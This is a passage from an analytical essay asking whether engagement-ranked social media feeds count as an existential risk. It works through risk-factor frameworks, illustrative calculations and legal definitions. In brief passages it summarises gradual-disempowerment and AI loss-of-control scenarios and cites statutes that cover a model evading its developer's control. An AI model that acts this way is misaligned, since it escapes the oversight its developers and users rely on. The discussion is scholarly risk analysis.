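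Liu and colleagues don't discuss feeds, but their scheme can be applied to them. They list ingrained distrust of governments and the media as a vulnerability because it undermines the response to a disaster, and a feed that spreads distrust makes this vulnerability worse. They would probably class it as "active", their term for a weakness that comes from negligence. That seems right for Facebook, which wanted more comments and reshares but also got more hostility.

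A feed can also increase exposure. A forged report of a missile launch does little harm on a website nobody reads, but a ranker could show it to millions of people within an hour, perhaps including some generals. Liu and colleagues' examples of exposure include optimisation processes that pursue a legitimate goal in increasingly perverse ways. At its worst, ranking by engagement fits that description.

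Because the formula multiplies its terms, a feed that raised vulnerability by 5% would raise the risk from every hazard it affected by 5%, and would add no risk if there were no hazard. We shouldn't take this too literally, because nobody has a unit for vulnerability, and distrust that cripples a vaccination campaign may not change the risk from an asteroid.

### Losing control without a collapse

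*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow catastrophe that needs no trigger and might look like prosperity for much of the time. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these institutions can't yet work without people.

American workers have received about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of that output, so firms mostly produce what people want. States need taxpayers, soldiers and citizens who comply voluntarily. Even a harmful ideology needs living believers, so it tends to disappear if it destroys its community.

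If AI replaced people in all these roles, the institutions would lose their main reason to keep people well off. Competition would push firms and governments to replace people, since those that refused would fall behind. In the milder version, people stay rich but lose their influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which flourish in some ways today but remain marginal in the states around them. In the harsher version, people can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems put these to more profitable use. Either way, humanity would permanently lose control of its future without anyone having planned it.

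Very little of this argument depends on feeds. Kulveit and colleagues mention recommendation algorithms mostly as precedents. These algorithms already make a small share of economic choices, have helped make online content more addictive, and have led creators to cater to their quirks. In the cultural part of the argument, AI systems would write much of the material as well as select it, and people would learn about the world largely through them. A feed full of AI-made videos would be one such system, so feeds could become what this part describes.

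Switching every platform to a newest-first feed would leave firms with the same reasons to replace their workers. If feeds stayed as they are but AI never became good enough to replace human labour, people would still earn wages, pay taxes and serve in armies, and institutions would still need them. A later classification of AI risks, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), also treats work as central. It describes a gradual loss of control in which capable AI comes into widespread use, people lose their jobs, and they can't afford to live.

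Feeds could still affect whether anyone stops the process. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from AI to spend their growing wealth on influencing public opinion, and owning a feed would be an efficient way to do that. But this is Harris's argument applied to disempowerment instead of a pandemic.

### Recovery and resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes only feedback that makes things worse. People notice what is happening to them, argue about what it means, organise and resist. Any of these responses could slow the decline, reverse it or send society in another direction.

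He overstates this a little. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries on the way down, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss why resistance might fail. But neither work estimates how strong the resistance would be, and in Kasirzadeh's account it sometimes makes the problem worse. When citizens resist surveillance, for example, governments respond by watching them more closely.

Disruptions have often led to repairs. In August 2003 about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, and two years later Congress passed a law to make grid reliability standards mandatory. Feeds have provoked reactions too, including the American lawsuits and Australia's age limit. Kulveit and colleagues say that society has slowly and painfully grown more aware of the dangers of social media algorithms. They expect AI to create subtler dangers faster than people can learn to handle them. That may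 be right, but it is a reason to worry more about newer systems than about feeds.

Resistance isn't always reassuring. Jedlička thinks that even before very advanced AI exists, people's reactions to its expected arrival could cause some of the most serious disruption.

A simple model with invented numbers shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that technology does one point of damage to a society's institutions each year, and that the society repairs a fixed fraction of its existing damage. Damage stops growing when repairs match new harm, at a level of

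yearly damage ÷ fraction repaired each year.

If the society repairs 5% of the damage each year, damage levels off at 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 points, so a society that would collapse at 30 points never reaches that threshold. But if distrust cut the repair rate to 3%, damage would rise toward 33 points and pass 30 after about 76 years.

The accumulative hypothesis therefore requires harm to build up faster than society can repair it. A feed that only added 5% to the yearly damage would raise the level from 20 points to 21. Feeds would be much more dangerous if they made society worse at repairing itself, as distrust does in Kasirzadeh's scenario, but nobody has measured that effect.

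Some harms can weaken the effects of others. People who distrust everything online are hard to manipulate with fake videos, and an angry population may be harder to keep under surveillance. Even when harms multiply each other's effects, their combined effect may be small if each harm is small. Five harms that each raise the chance of collapse by 10% would together raise it by 61% if their effects multiply and by 50% if they add, so a chance of 0.1% would become about 0.16% or 0.15%. Multiplication makes a large difference only when the individual effects are large. If each harm doubled the chance, the five together would make collapse 32 times as likely if their effects multiplied, compared with 6 times if they added.

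Kasirzadeh suggests that societies may have thresholds, like a glass that seems sound under growing pressure until it shatters. Power grids can behave this way, because one failure can overload the next component and start a cascade. Applying the idea to feeds would require showing that social trust has such a threshold and roughly where it lies, which Kasirzadeh leaves to future research.

She does reply to the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She argues that the modern world is far more connected and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can spread. This explains why a collapse might reach everywhere, but not why it would last. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. Her case would be stronger with Liu and colleagues' observation that formerly separate civilisations have merged into one. If that one fell,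 it might have no unaffected neighbours to preserve its knowledge and help it rebuild. Even so, some survivors would probably have books, and on Bostrom's timescale they could take a million years to rebuild.

The need for the damage to be permanent is a reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, though Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think so. A superintelligent AI that had seized control could prevent recovery forever, and so could the AI systems that hold the resources in Kulveit and colleagues' account. Nothing comparable would prevent a distrustful population in a blackout from recovering.

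### Measuring what one factor contributes

None of this gives a size for the risk. Kasirzadeh treats the quantification of accumulative risk as an open problem and proposes computer simulations. Ord offers a simpler measure in *The Precipice*:

contribution of a factor = total existential risk at its present level − total existential risk at its lowest achievable level.

He applied this reasoning to war between great powers. He guessed that if we somehow knew no such war would happen this century, about a tenth of all existential risk would disappear. He put the total risk at about one in six, so on his estimates great-power war contributed more than one percentage point.

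The measure suits feeds because it counts every path from a feed to a catastrophe, including paths nobody has thought of. Anyone using it must first decide what the lowest achievable level is. That could mean no social media, a newest-first feed, or a ranker that demotes hostile posts, and the result might depend on the choice. On Facebook, a newest-first feed meant fewer insults but more untrustworthy posts, so it might lower one risk and raise another.

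Contributions measured in this way can add up to more than the total risk. Suppose that civilisation has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that a collapse requires both a cyberattack on the grid and a population too distrustful to cooperate. Preventing either would remove the entire 1%, so each contributes 1%, and the contributions add up to 2%. This double counting is harmless when we are deciding what to fix, because fixing either cause would remove the full 1%. For dividing up blame, a method from game theory called the Shapley value works better. It averages each cause's contribution over all the orders in which the causes could be removed, and here it would assign half of the risk to each.

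### An illustrative calculation

The nuclear path is the easiest to put into numbers. All the inputs here are illustrative, and nobody has measured the crucial one, the effect of feeds on the chance of war. Suppose that with feeds at their lowest achievable level, the chance of a full nuclear war this century would be 20%, and that such a war would have a 2% chance of being an existential catastrophe. The existential risk from nuclear war is then

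0.20 × 0.02 = 0.004, or 0.4%.

If present-day feeds raise the chance of war from 20% to 21%, the risk of existential catastrophe from war rises from 0.40% to 0.42%, an increase of 0.02 percentage points.

To see how much of the future this puts at stake, suppose that total existential risk would otherwise be 15%, and that a future after an existential catastrophe is worth no more than extinction. Feeds then lower the chance of a good future from 85% to 84.98%, which removes

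0.0002 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.00024,

or about 0.024% of the future's expected value. For Greaves, an existential catastrophe has to destroy a large fraction of the future's value. Even if half were enough, that would be about two thousand times as large a loss. Feeds could not reach it by this path even if they made nuclear war certain. Raising the chance of war from 20% to 100% would add 1.6 percentage points of existential risk and remove less than 2% of the future's expected value.

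Yet if the catastrophe is extinction, an added risk of 0.02% from feeds means 1.6 million more expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive. That figure is an average over a 0.02% chance that everyone dies because of feeds and a 99.98% chance that nobody dies in this way.

The figure also leaves out wars that humanity would survive. In this example, feeds raise the chance of war by one percentage point, and 98% of these wars are not existential. If a survivable war killed a billion people, the added risk of such wars would mean about 10 million expected deaths among people alive today, six times as many as the added risk of extinction.

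The result changes enormously with the inputs.

| Case | Chance of war | Chance that a war is existential | Effect of feeds on the chance of war | Added existential risk (percentage points) | Added expected deaths, if extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 20% | 2% | +5% | 0.02 | 1.6 million |
| War rarely existential | 20% | 0.1% | +5% | 0.001 | 80,000 |
| Feeds matter more | 20% | 2% | +20% | 0.08 | 6.4 million |
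| Everything low | 5% | 0.1% | +1% | 0.00005 | 4,000 |
| Everything high | 40% | 10% | +20% | 0.8 | 64 million |
| Feeds calm crises | 20% | 2% | −5% | −0.02 | −1.6 million |

The highest result is 16,000 times the lowest positive one. With total risk still at 15%, even the highest removes less than 1% of the future's expected value, so on this path feeds fall far below Greaves's threshold in every row. Whether feeds are an important risk factor depends almost entirely on which row is most accurate.

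These figures cover only one path. If feeds weakened society against every danger and raised the whole 15% by a twentieth, they would add 0.75 percentage points, not far below Ord's figure for great-power war. That would be an enormous contribution, but claiming it would require evidence that feeds worsen dangers as different as engineered pandemics and advanced AI by similar proportions. Most of the added risk would also come from whichever danger we had already judged the greatest.

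Crisis exercises might narrow the range a little. Researchers could give teams of former officials the same simulated crisis, vary only the order in which posts reach them, and count how often each group escalates. The results would be a rough guide at best, because the players would know that no lives were at stake, but the exercises would test how ranking affects the sort of people who make such decisions.

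### When almost anything is a risk factor

Tabloids and bad schools might be risk factors too. Liu and colleagues even list greetings that involve physical contact as an example of a vulnerability, because they spread disease. Shaking hands presumably raises the chance of a civilisation-ending pandemic by a minute amount.

Because Ord's measure is quantitative, we can ignore handshakes while accepting that they add some risk. Feeds might deserve little more attention than handshakes in the table's lowest case, but in the highest they would deserve discussion alongside great-power war.

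A deeper objection is that we may not know whether feeds raise or lower the risk. In Greaves's example of helping someone across a road, the good and bad possibilities cancel out. Feeds are different because we know of specific ways they could affect the risk, but these work in both directions, since feeds spread corrections as well as rumours.

Suppose we think it 60% likely that feeds raise the chance of nuclear war by 5%, and 40% likely that they lower it by 5%. On average, they raise it by

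(0.6 × 5%) − (0.4 × 5%) = 1%.

With the other starting figures unchanged, the added existential risk falls from 0.02 percentage points to 0.004, and the expected deaths fall from 1.6 million to 320,000. If feeds were equally likely to raise or lower the risk, both figures would be zero. Feeds could still be harmful, because their real effect would be 0.02 percentage points in one direction or the other, and it would be well worth finding out which.

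We may be able to judge the effect of a specific change to ranked feeds without knowing the effect of feeds as a whole. We may never learn whether feeds have made nuclear war more or less likely, but we could still have good reason to think that a platform would reduce the danger by not promoting an unconfirmed report of a nuclear strike in the first hour after the report appears. This rule might also delay a true report, but governments have faster and more reliable ways to learn of a strike than a feed.

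## Where does ordinary social harm end and existential concern begin, and what turns on it?

Calling something an existential risk affects which problems attract money, research and laws. Some precautions are sensible with or without the label, such as a platform holding back unconfirmed reports of a nuclear strike. Scholars and legislatures have drawn several lines between serious harm and catastrophe, but for different purposes and with very different numerical thresholds.

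### Where others have drawn the line

Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković gave rough bounds for a global catastrophe in their introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). California's *SB 53* (2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, both about the most powerful AI models, define "catastrophic risk". The European Union uses the term "systemic risk" in the *Digital Services Act* (2022), which regulates online services, and the *AI Act* (2024), which regulates AI systems and models. The European Commission's voluntary code of practice (2025) explains how developers of general-purpose AI can comply with the AI Act.

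| Term | What qualifies | Does it cover feeds? |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe (Bostrom and Ćirković) | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would count; 10,000 deaths or $10 billion would not | Yes, since any cause counts |
| Catastrophic risk (California and New York) | A foreseeable and material risk that a frontier AI model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving one of three kinds of conduct | No, not ordinary feeds |
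| Systemic risk (Digital Services Act) | Actual or foreseeable harm to rights, elections, public health, minors and other listed interests, from a service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU; no minimum number of victims | Yes, explicitly |
| Systemic risk (AI Act and its code) | A significant impact on the EU from the most capable general-purpose models, which the law presumes to include any that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train; no minimum number of victims | Only if such a model runs the feed |

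Bostrom and Ćirković left the wide range between their two figures open. We also can't tell from the number of deaths whether a global catastrophe is existential. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment in which the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only extinction prevents all later human history. Today the smaller war would leave about 80 million survivors, whose descendants might recover. A feed could therefore contribute to billions of deaths without contributing to an existential catastrophe.

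The American laws set the bar for harm far lower, at fifty victims, where Bostrom and Ćirković considered 10,000 too few. But the harm counts only if it comes from a single incident in which a frontier model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft. The atrocities in Myanmar had far more than fifty victims, but they would not qualify, because Facebook's ranker was not a frontier model, the killing was not a single incident, and incitement is not on the list.

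A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Even a recommender built from a language model can fall well below that. Kuaishou's OneRec-Think started from a model with eight billion parameters. A common rule of thumb multiplies six operations by the number of parameters and by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. If the text was 36 trillion tokens long, training took about

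6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is less than a fiftieth of the American threshold and about a sixth of the European one. A company could cross both by adapting a much larger model for its feed. Under SB 53, however, a slow rise in political hatred would still not count, because it is not a single incident.

The figure of 50 probably reflects a wish for matching rules more than any theory of catastrophe. New York's legislature originally set the threshold at 100 victims. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a notice from the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor negotiated an amendment and signed it in March 2026. The amended law adopts California's definition and takes effect in January 2027. Both states also passed separate laws in 2024 restricting personalised feeds for children whose parents have not consented.

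The Digital Services Act comes closest to addressing the complaints about feeds. It requires the largest platforms to assess their risks at least once a year and weigh how severe and how probable each one is. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, say companies should pay particular attention to recommender systems and, where necessary, correct the criteria those systems use. They also mention interfaces that may encourage behavioural addictions.

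The European Board for Digital Services (2026), a body of national regulators, links recommenders that maximise engagement to compulsive use in its second annual survey of these risks. The survey relies heavily on assessments by companies and civil society groups, so the link is a considered official view but not an independent measurement of cause and effect.

A risk can be "systemic" under this law without being enormous. The Board also lists breaches of intellectual property among the most prominent systemic risks, and the services that must make these assessments include Wikipedia and Google Maps. The threshold of 45 million users, about a tenth of the EU's population, measures a service's reach rather than the damage it does. *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* criticises the law's vague definitions of the risks. That vagueness makes it harder to tell whether a company has complied,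 but it lets regulators act on slow harms that would never count as an incident in California.

One part of the law treats feeds almost as a risk factor. During a serious threat to public security or health, such as a war or a pandemic, the Commission can require platforms to take urgent measures, which might include changing their algorithms. The recitals limit this power to strictly necessary measures. The power would be the obvious legal basis for asking a platform not to promote unconfirmed reports of a nuclear strike.

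The code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to examine four systemic risks in particular. Dangerous weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control resemble the risks on the American list. The fourth, harmful manipulation, covers the use of AI to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people making important decisions. This resembles Harris's complaint about feeds, but the code applies to very capable general-purpose models. When a large platform builds such a model into its service, the AI Act largely relies on the Digital Services Act to deal with the risks.

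### Four questions

None of these legal definitions was designed to identify existential risks. Four questions do this better:

- How many people does the harm reach, and over how many generations?
- How badly does it affect them?
- Can society still notice the harm and correct it?
- Is the feed itself the catastrophe, a cause of it, or a condition that makes it more likely?

The questions about reach and severity come from Bostrom's grid. The question about correction is a practical substitute for asking whether a harm is permanent. Nobody can observe that a harm will last a million years, but we can see whether people still complain about it, whether independent researchers can measure it, and whether anyone has both the power and a reason to change its cause. People can notice a harm without being able to correct it; almost everyone in a bitterly divided country may know that it is divided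 and still not know how to fix it.

A harm is an existential catastrophe only if the first three questions all have extreme answers. The answer to the question about the feed's role then determines whether the feed is itself an existential risk or only a risk factor.

| Case | Reach | Severity | Can society notice and correct it? | Role of the feed | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsive use by teenagers | Many millions of people, mostly in one generation so far | Mild for most, crushing for a few | Yes; courts and regulators are already acting | Possible cause, along with other features of the app | Ordinary social harm, sometimes grave |
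| Polarisation | Whole countries, for decades | Usually endurable | People notice it, but correction is slow and uncertain | Contributing condition, of unknown importance | Social harm and possible risk factor |
| Mass atrocity | A people and their descendants | Crushing | Nothing can restore the dead; others can punish the killers and try to prevent a repetition | Contributing condition, perhaps a cause of some of the violence | Local catastrophe |
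| Weakened pandemic response | Potentially everyone alive | Endurable to crushing | Usually, though perhaps too late for that outbreak | Contributing condition; the disease does the killing | Global catastrophe at worst, unless survivors can't recover; risk factor |
| Locked-in values | Almost all later generations | Depends on the values; crushing if they rule out most of what is worthwhile | No, or the values would not be locked in | Contributing condition, or a cause if it spread the values | Existential catastrophe if the values are bad enough |

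Value lock-in is the only case almost certain to meet the tests of reach and permanence, but it is also the most speculative. Teenagers, divided countries and the Rohingya have already suffered the harms in the first three rows, however much or little feeds contributed.

The table also shows what would have to change for a case to become existential. A hundred times as many compulsive users would be a much larger problem, but people could still correct it. It would be more worrying if feeds damaged people's judgement so badly that a generation raised on them came to run the schools, courts and companies and no longer saw anything to correct. Even that would be existential only if it continued through all the generations that followed.

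Someone mainly worried about existential risk therefore has a particular reason to protect people's ability to notice harm. The Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers access to platforms' data to study systemic risks. If feeds were slowly making people worse at judging feeds, outside researchers would be among the few who could show it, though their access might do little for a teenager who can't stop scrolling tonight.

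The classifications are only as reliable as the answers, and those about severity are the easiest to dispute. It isn't obvious, for example, that a mass atrocity is merely "local".

### The genocide objection

*Endgame Philosophy*, from Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods's book *Calamity Theory*, argues that genocide already meets Bostrom's definition of existential risk. People who commit genocide want to permanently remove some ways of being human from the earth and replace them with a new one. Schuster and Woods see this as a permanent constraint on humanity's potential, which is what Bostrom says an existential risk threatens.

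Schuster and Woods draw on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who thought that totalitarian movements wanted to transform human nature and that the concentration camps were laboratories for doing so. In this view, a regime that can permanently strip people of any place in political life has destroyed their existence as human beings even before it kills them. Schuster and Woods add that no political or technical arrangement can guarantee that this will never happen again, so the whole species remains in danger.

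They also think the usual definition distorts our view of history. The Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte points out that Indigenous peoples have already endured much of what others now fear from climate change, including ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and cultural disintegration. Describing the end of the world as something that might happen for the first time this century overlooks people whose world has already ended.

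The natural reply is that this confuses one people with all of humanity. Bostrom agreed in 2002 that genocide can be "terminal" for its victims, citing the destruction of several Native American nations. He called it local because the rest of humanity goes on, with most of its possible future still ahead. On this account, he already recognised in his definition that the loss is total and permanent for those who suffer it.

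Wanting to remake humanity permanently is also different from doing so. The Nazi regime lasted twelve years. If it had conquered the world and made itself impossible to overthrow, Bostrom would have counted that as an existential catastrophe because it would have ruled everyone permanently.

This reply only partly answers the objection, because an existential *risk* needs only some chance of a permanent result. A genocidal movement that wants to rule the world and has some chance of doing so poses an existential risk even if it later fails. Schuster and Woods are therefore right about some genocides, but not about genocide in general. The Burmese army, for example, had no aims beyond its own country.

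They could also reject Bostrom's measure of potential. He assumes, for simplicity, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. If we add up lives this way, the growth of other populations can soon outweigh the loss of a small people. But nobody else can replace that people's language, memories and way of living. Someone who thinks each people has a value that can't be measured by adding up lives may reasonably say that humanity's potential suffers drastic and permanent damage whenever a people disappears.

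That view is coherent, but thousands of languages have died out, many through conquest or forced assimilation, and on this view a large number of those losses might count as existential catastrophes. We would then need another term for the loss of everyone's future at once. Keeping "existential risk" for that loss seems clearer, as long as nobody takes it as a ranking of moral importance.

Bostrom's own writing can make this mistake easy. He observes that the Holocaust and the world wars scarcely register on a graph of world population. Schuster and Woods reasonably object that a population curve leaves out most of what a genocide destroys. But in the same paper, Bostrom also relies on genocide being wrong. He reasons that if a small genocide is wrong, and a large one no less so, then killing everyone is presumably wrong too.

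The dispute changes very little about what a company that runs a feed should do. Facebook contributed to an atrocity against one people in Myanmar, which Schuster and Woods would call an existential catastrophe and Bostrom would not. The evidence about Facebook's conduct is the same on either view, and so is its duty not to help people who are inciting murder. Schuster and Woods's objection does have a practical use for researchers. In March 2020 they found 7,166 papers on genocide in an academic database and only 100 on human extinction, so anyone studying how propaganda prepares a society for mass killing would do well to start with the papers on genocide.

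### What maxipok does to small probabilities

The label can make a great difference to someone deciding where to do the most good. Bostrom proposes a rule called maxipok, which tells us to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids an existential catastrophe. He bases it on the size of the future. With his most conservative figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would save, on average,

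10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or 100 million.

Applying the rule to feeds makes the estimated harm more than a million times greater, without any change in the evidence. The illustrative calculation about nuclear war assumed, with an invented number, that feeds added 0.02 percentage points to existential risk. If the catastrophe was extinction, that meant 1.6 million expected deaths among people now alive. Counting everyone who might live later raises the expected loss to two trillion lives.

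Anyone who accepts this arithmetic has a strong incentive to describe a favourite cause as existential, but the arithmetic is also a reason to avoid careless action. If a well-meant change to a feed raised existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, perhaps by hiding a true warning, the expected loss would also be 100 million lives. Bostrom notes that even saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more through its indirect effect on existential risk than through the lives saved, and that this effect could be good or bad. When we don't know which it is, multiplying the effect by 10¹⁶ raises the stakes without resolving the uncertainty.

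Maxipok would not automatically make feeds a high priority either, because work on feeds competes with every other way of reducing existential risk. A million dollars spent on detecting new diseases might reduce the risk more, with less doubt about whether it would reduce or increase it. To recommend spending the money on feeds instead, someone would need to show how much a particular change to feeds would reduce the risk and what it would cost.

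Bostrom calls maxipok a rule of thumb and says there are clearly other moral ends. He intends it for people who act out of impersonal concern for humanity and want to use their limited resources well. But a company that shows a dangerous diet to a sick child owes her protection from harm that its own product causes, even though her illness doesn't change the chance of extinction.

### A million lost years

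Even without causing a catastrophe, feeds might do a great deal of harm by making ordinary hours a little worse. Vendrov and Nixon tried to quantify this in 2019. They added Netflix's 140 million hours a day to about a billion each for Facebook and YouTube, and rounded generously to 2.4 billion. That is equivalent to 100 million people using these services at every moment of the year, or 100 million user-years annually.

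They then guessed that people's wellbeing during this time was 1% worse than it would be with recommenders that matched what users cared about. The loss comes to

100 million × 0.01 = 1 million

quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) every year. A QALY is a year of life in full health, or a longer period in worse health. For comparison, malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, most of them young children, and so costs more than 30 million years of life. If the estimate is right, imperfect recommenders do perhaps a thirtieth as much damage as one of the world's worst diseases.

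The estimate depends on the 1% figure, which Vendrov and Nixon acknowledged was a guess. They could easily imagine the answer being a hundred times larger or smaller, so the loss might be anywhere between 10,000 and 100 million QALYs. Recommenders would be a minor problem for such a huge industry at the low end and worse than malaria at the high end. Vendrov and Nixon also saw about a 30% chance that their whole model was wrong in a way that dramatically undermined the analysis. Vendrov added that he had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything".

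An approving reader still doubted that we can compare a QALY gained from better articles with one gained from preventing malaria. The doubt is fair, because health economists designed the measure for illness, not boredom or regret. The estimate also assumes a better recommender that nobody had built. It doesn't show that people would be happier without any recommender, and some might be less happy.

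A loss of a million QALYs could mean that every hour was 1% worse, or that a fiftieth of the hours were 50% worse and the rest were unaffected. If the harm is spread evenly, improving the ranking for everyone makes sense. If it falls on a small group, such as teenagers with eating disorders, a company could prevent most of it by protecting them, without most users noticing the change.

Vendrov and Nixon hoped that better recommenders would also help with advanced AI. They used an estimate from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which put the scale of AI risk at 3 billion QALYs a year, and guessed that their proposal would reduce that risk by 0.01% to 0.1%. The reduction would be worth 300,000 to 3 million QALYs a year, roughly as much as the direct harm to users, although their overall scoring favoured the indirect benefit. A reader who rejected their claims about advanced AI could still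 consider the million QALYs of direct harm reason enough to improve feeds.

Rohin Shah questioned even that part of the case. He argued that without good evidence of a specific problem, we can't be confident that changing a feed will help. A system that cut out "mindless fun" might make life worse for people who wanted it. His objection applies most strongly to sweeping changes for everyone, and less to measures that address a clear problem, such as not recommending extreme diets to children.

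### Does existential talk distract from present harm?

If ordinary harm is reason enough to act, talking about extinction might do more harm than good. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue this about superintelligent AI in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They say governments can pass only so many laws, researchers have limited time, and the public tends to focus on a few subjects, so treating extinction by AI as a global priority would take resources from existing problems such as surveillance, disinformation and harm to workers.

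They compare the argument for prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite punishment makes even a tiny chance of hell outweigh everything else. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives are finite, but they can outweigh other concerns in a similar way when nobody can check the probability. They also fear that laws designed for a hypothetical superintelligence would fit present problems badly. Limits on releasing AI models openly might keep a dangerous system from people who would misuse it, but they could also make it harder to study how companies' models work or to prevent monopolies.

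Richards and colleagues don't want research on existential risk to stop, and they think dealing with present dangers would also reduce some distant ones. They consider AI that manipulates people and damages democracy bad enough to deserve action without being existential, and someone could say the same about recommender feeds.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. Their three survey experiments, published in 2025, had 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read headlines describing AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, which worried them much more to begin with.

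This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that more worry about extinction must mean less about everything else. It is weaker evidence about how institutions behave, because committees have limited time for hearings and foundations have limited money for grants. The experiments also concerned AI in general, and they measured reactions to headlines, not the effect of years of campaigning. To test the rest of the charge, researchers could examine whether legislatures and funders spent less time and money on present harms as their interest in extinction grew.

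Recent legislation shows no obvious sign of such a trade. California restricted children's feeds in 2024 and passed its law on catastrophic AI risk a year later. The EU kept the Digital Services Act when it began regulating general-purpose AI. There may still have been some distraction, because we can't see which laws these legislatures would have passed otherwise.

Describing feeds themselves as an existential risk also invites companies to defend themselves against the wrong accusation, a problem the experiments did not address. If campaigners say that a feed could end civilisation, the company can correctly reply that the evidence is thin. It may then appear to have won the argument without saying anything about whether the feed harms teenagers or helped people to incite violence.

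### Urgent without being existential

Leaded petrol shows how serious a harm can be without being existential. Companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and the last country to allow it in cars stopped in 2021. The lead reached people almost everywhere over several generations and permanently damaged many children's brains. In 2021, the United Nations Environment Programme estimated that the worldwide phase-out was preventing more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

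Leaded petrol harmed people worldwide for about a century, but it did not destroy humanity's future, and people eventually noticed the harm and removed the cause. Governments could justify banning it without showing that it was an existential risk. Governments and companies still delayed for decades, which shows that being able to correct a harm is no excuse for correcting it slowly.

The evidence against feeds is much weaker than the evidence against lead, so the comparison doesn't justify banning them. But it suggests better grounds for urgency than the chance of extinction. A harm deserves quick action if it is happening now, the evidence for it is reasonably good, and someone can reduce it without giving up too much. Some changes to feeds may well meet that standard. Demoting the most hostile political posts, for example, seemed to help users of X without clearly hurting the platform.
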